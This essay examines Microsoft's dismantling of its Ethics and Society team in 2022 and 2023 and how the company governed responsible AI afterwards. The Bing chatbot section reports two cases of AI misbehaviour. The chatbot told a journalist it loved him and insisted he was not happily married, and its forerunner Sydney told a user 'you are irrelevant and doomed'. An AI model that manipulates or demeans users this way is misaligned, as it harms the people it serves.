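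This explains less about the two remedies, which were within Microsoft's power. A marketplace for artists would have been a new business, and a product team would understandably balk at building one before a launch. Blocking artists' names was a much smaller request. Users could have got round a filter by describing an artist's style, but it would have stopped the simple prompts the testers had tried.

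The team's commercial argument was also weaker for the image tool than for the voice service, where limits could reassure customers worried about fraud. The team was asking Microsoft to accept more work and a more restricted image tool to avoid a scandal that might never happen, at a time when executives wanted to get OpenAI's technology to customers quickly.

The team had some authority over the voice service. Lo and her colleagues could turn down the company that wanted to recreate dead people's voices because Microsoft had already agreed to vet its customers. But no member's account describes being able to hold back a launch or make a product team accept a remedy. The Office of Responsible AI could impose requirements through a Sensitive Uses review, but in Platformer's report, neither the employees nor Microsoft mentions such a review of Bing Image Creator.

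## The October 2022 reorganisation, the March 2023 layoff and what followed

In October 2022, the month Bing Image Creator reached its first test countries, Microsoft cut the Ethics and Society team, which once had about 30 people, to roughly seven. Most of those who left the team moved to other jobs at Microsoft. In March 2023, the company eliminated the rest of the team. Much of what the public knows about those months comes from Platformer, which obtained audio of a meeting and spoke to current and former employees.

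### The October meeting

John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, met the team after the reorganisation. He said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on the organisation to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast. He said much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure.

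One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's negative effects on society were significant and had always worried the team. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered. He said the pressures were the same and the team did not have his view of them. When employees asked about the team's future, he told them it was not going away but "evolving". More of the effort would go into individual product teams, and the central hub would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities.

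The recording is the best evidence in the story because in it a senior executive explains the decision to the people it affected. It is still only second-hand evidence of what Scott and Nadella wanted. Montgomery may have been passing on their wishes accurately, or he may have been making his own decision easier to defend. In the remarks Platformer quotes, he says they wanted speed, but not that either of them told him to break up the team.

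Microsoft had clear commercial reasons to move quickly. It had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

### The end of the team

The remaining members told Platformer that a group of seven struggled to carry out its plans. They had begun to consider what might happen when Microsoft released tools built on OpenAI's models to a global audience. On 6 March 2023, they were told to join a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery, where they learned that the team was closing after all. Platformer counts the team among the 10,000 people Microsoft was laying off across the company.

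Platformer's unnamed employee sources are the only basis for some of the story, including the claim that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in the long-term thinking the team specialised in. These employees had reason to be angry because they had lost their jobs or their colleagues, but they were also among the few people who could have known.

In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, confirmed the outline of these events in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that the company had moved former members into user research and design teams and then wound down the rest of the group, "which affected seven people". She presented this as a choice about which structure works best and did not mention the pressure to ship or the wider layoffs.

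Montgomery had also talked about moving work into product teams, so the two explanations overlap. His explanation deserves more weight on the motive because he gave it inside the company, months before Microsoft had to respond to press coverage.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and the Aether committee after the layoff, and two months later Crampton named both as members of the Responsible AI Council. Most of the Ethics and Society team had moved to other jobs before the layoff, so the company did not fire 30 ethicists at once. Platformer gives the team's size in 2020 but not just before the reorganisation, so the number who transferred is uncertain.

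### Two readings of the break-up

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to make sure its principles shaped the design of its products. One said the decision left a gap in the overall design of AI products and in how people experience them. "We've exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk," this person said.

Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing, with more people in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI than six years earlier. A spokesperson told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that some of the added staff in product teams were "dedicated" to making sure colleagues followed the AI principles. The spokesperson also said that investing in the work sometimes meant changing team structures to make them more effective.

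Crampton argued that "a single team or a single discipline" could never have done the job. Microsoft had instead placed specialists throughout the company, as it does for privacy, security and accessibility. She also pointed to new investment in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4.

The comparison with security is partly right, because a specialist inside a product team sees the product every day, whereas a small central group can reach only some teams. But security specialists can often point to a rule or a failed test. The Ethics and Society team spent much of its time on questions that Microsoft had no rule for yet, such as whether a customer could recreate a dead person's voice. A researcher who raises such a question inside a product team may well report to the manager who wants to ship the product.

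Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft several years earlier and seen ethical principles embedded across the company. She told Meyer that the effort was still "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

There would be good evidence for Microsoft's reading if former members were doing the same work in their new teams, with time set aside for it, and products were changing as a result. The employees' reading would gain support if the team's methods fell out of use, or if Microsoft released products with harms that interviews with the people affected would probably have revealed. A growing headcount is consistent with either reading.

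Steph Ballard has since taken the team's approach into a senior job at Microsoft, but the company has dropped Judgment Call and community juries from its public toolkit.

Microsoft still does research with people outside the company. Its 2026 transparency report describes a youth council, workshops with teenagers, and work with communities in East Africa and South Asia on designing AI together. This is similar to the interviews and juries that the Ethics and Society team ran. The workshops with teenagers, though, are meant to produce guidance on AI companions "by teens, for teens". That guidance may well help young users, but producing it is different from getting an engineer to change the companion.

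### What the staff numbers count

Microsoft said its investment in responsible AI was growing, and Crampton gave staff figures for May 2023. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. She said the company would hire more people and move some existing staff to full-time work on responsible AI.

In its first transparency report, Microsoft said its responsible AI community had grown from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6%. More than half, or at least 200 people, now worked on responsible AI full time. The full-time group had therefore grown by 70 or more while the total grew by about 58, so the number of part-timers must have fallen. This fits People Matters' *Microsoft goes all-in on responsible AI, team now exceeds 400 people*, which attributes the growth to both new hires and staff reassigned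 from other work.

This supports the claim that Microsoft was spending more on responsible AI. It is weak evidence about design work, because the count includes policy, engineering, research and sales. A lawyer who studies new regulation and a psychologist who interviews voice actors would each count as one. Microsoft could have doubled the first group, lost most of the second and still reported a higher total. For comparison, 30 designers and researchers would have made up almost a quarter of Crampton's 129 full-time staff.

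The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) also questioned the size of the total. It allowed for the equivalent of 300 full-time staff and compared that with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. On those figures, at most about 4% of the AI workforce was working on responsibility. The ratio is rough because some of the 300 probably worked in sales or policy and would not be counted among the 7,133. One would also expect a low share if ordinary engineers do much of the responsibility work while building products, as Microsoft says they should.

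Training reaches far more people. By 2026, 99% of employees had completed a business conduct course that prominently featured responsible AI, and more than 3,000 engineers had attended workshops on threats to AI agents. Such training can teach an engineer to look for a known attack, but finding out how a product will affect people who never chose to use it takes time that a course cannot provide.

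### Bing's chatbot and the test in India

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023, a month before it closed the team. The chatbot soon produced strange conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that in one, it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and insisted that he was not happily married.

OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risk of "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it put an early version of OpenAI's model into Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Digital Trends infers that Microsoft ignored the warning, although the company may have tried to fix the problem and failed. Brad Smith wrote in a blog post quoted by Semafor that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms, built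 ways to measure them and worked on mitigations.

An early sign of trouble came on 23 November 2022, when someone in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a company chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft confirmed to Fortune that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. It had not disclosed the Indian test at first, and Semafor argued that Microsoft's own transparency principle required it to share at least such basic information.

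The more serious allegation is that Microsoft skipped a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4. But according to two later accounts, both drawing on insiders, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. One is an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and the other is a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026.

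Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the *New Yorker* article. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told the *New York Times* that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, does not establish whether the board had approved the model's use. The board may still have reviewed GPT-4 properly before the wider release, in which case Microsoft's own description would also be true.

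The forum complaint came within weeks of the October reorganisation, but no evidence connects the test to the cut. The joint board, not the Ethics and Society team, was responsible for clearing the model. If the insiders are right, the episode is still a problem for Microsoft's reading, because the company was asking people to trust formal processes in place of a separate team and had apparently bypassed one of those processes.

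### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

On 6 March 2024, exactly a year after the call that ended the team, a Microsoft engineer named Shane Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board of directors. He said that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, made offensive and harmful pictures too easily. Jones called himself a whistleblower and had already met Senate staff, according to Fortune (2024). The commission confirmed receiving his letter but did not comment further.

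Jones led software engineering work on AI products for retail customers. The Durango Herald reported that he had spent three months trying to get his concerns addressed. One of his biggest worries was that the tool could add harmful content to a picture even when the prompt was harmless, and he gave the example of "car accident". In response, Microsoft pointed to its "robust internal reporting channels".

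SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) explains that Copilot Designer was a new name for Bing Image Creator, the product that the Ethics and Society team's 2022 memo was about. Jones's letter is weak evidence that the memo's warnings came true, because he complained about harmful images, while the parts of the memo that Platformer published are about artists. The tool also ran on a newer OpenAI model by then. The letter shows that an engineer in 2024 had lost confidence in the internal channels, but it cannot show that the old team would have caught the faults he found.

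Microsoft's more recent account of image safety is closer to his concerns than to theirs. Bing Image Creator now uses a Microsoft model, MAI-Image-2. In the 2026 report, the company says the model's developers focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. A company can test for these serious harms by looking at the pictures, but no single image shows that an illustrator has lost commissions. Finding that out requires asking illustrators, the kind of research the Ethics and Society team did. Microsoft may deal with artists' interests elsewhere, but their absence from this list gives the employees' reading some support.

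### The Responsible AI Council and Kevin Scott

By 2026 Microsoft was describing a chain of responsible AI oversight that runs from the board of directors to individual product groups. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee hears regularly from the company's responsible AI leaders. Below it, Smith and Scott jointly lead the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales. Leaders in each division put policy changes into effect and work with the responsible AI champions inside product groups.

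In 2023, Crampton had described a Council where representatives of research, policy and engineering, including Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, sat with the senior business managers who had to carry out the work. In the 2026 description, the members are the vice presidents. Experts may still attend, but the emphasis has moved towards people who run parts of the business.

A group that meets four times a year can set priorities and settle a few disputes. It could not look closely at the thousands of AI features Microsoft reviews annually, so much depends on the division leaders and champions. The champions are the closest thing to a successor to the Ethics and Society team, since they too help product teams with everyday decisions. Because they belong to the groups they advise, they know the product better than a visiting researcher would, but probably find it harder to tell their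 own managers to slow down.

Scott has a similar conflict at a much higher level when a safeguard would delay a launch. In Montgomery's account, he was one of the two executives pressing to release OpenAI's models quickly. He also helps lead the body that oversees whether Microsoft releases AI responsibly, and by 2026 his title included executive vice president of AI.

Crampton sees this as a strength. She argues that responsible AI has to start at the top, as Newman had argued in the Berkeley study, and that the joint leadership of Smith and Scott shows the company is serious. The history of the Ethics and Society team supports her case, because its members apparently could not get living artists' names blocked in Bing Image Creator, a change that an executive in Scott's position could have ordered quickly.

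But Scott could just as easily have decided against it. Smith's place beside him offers some protection, particularly as Crampton reported to Smith, not Scott, when she described the arrangement in 2023. The board committee could offer more if its members hear about disagreements as well as progress. One documented case of the Council holding back a product that Scott wanted to release would be better evidence than anything in the organisation chart.
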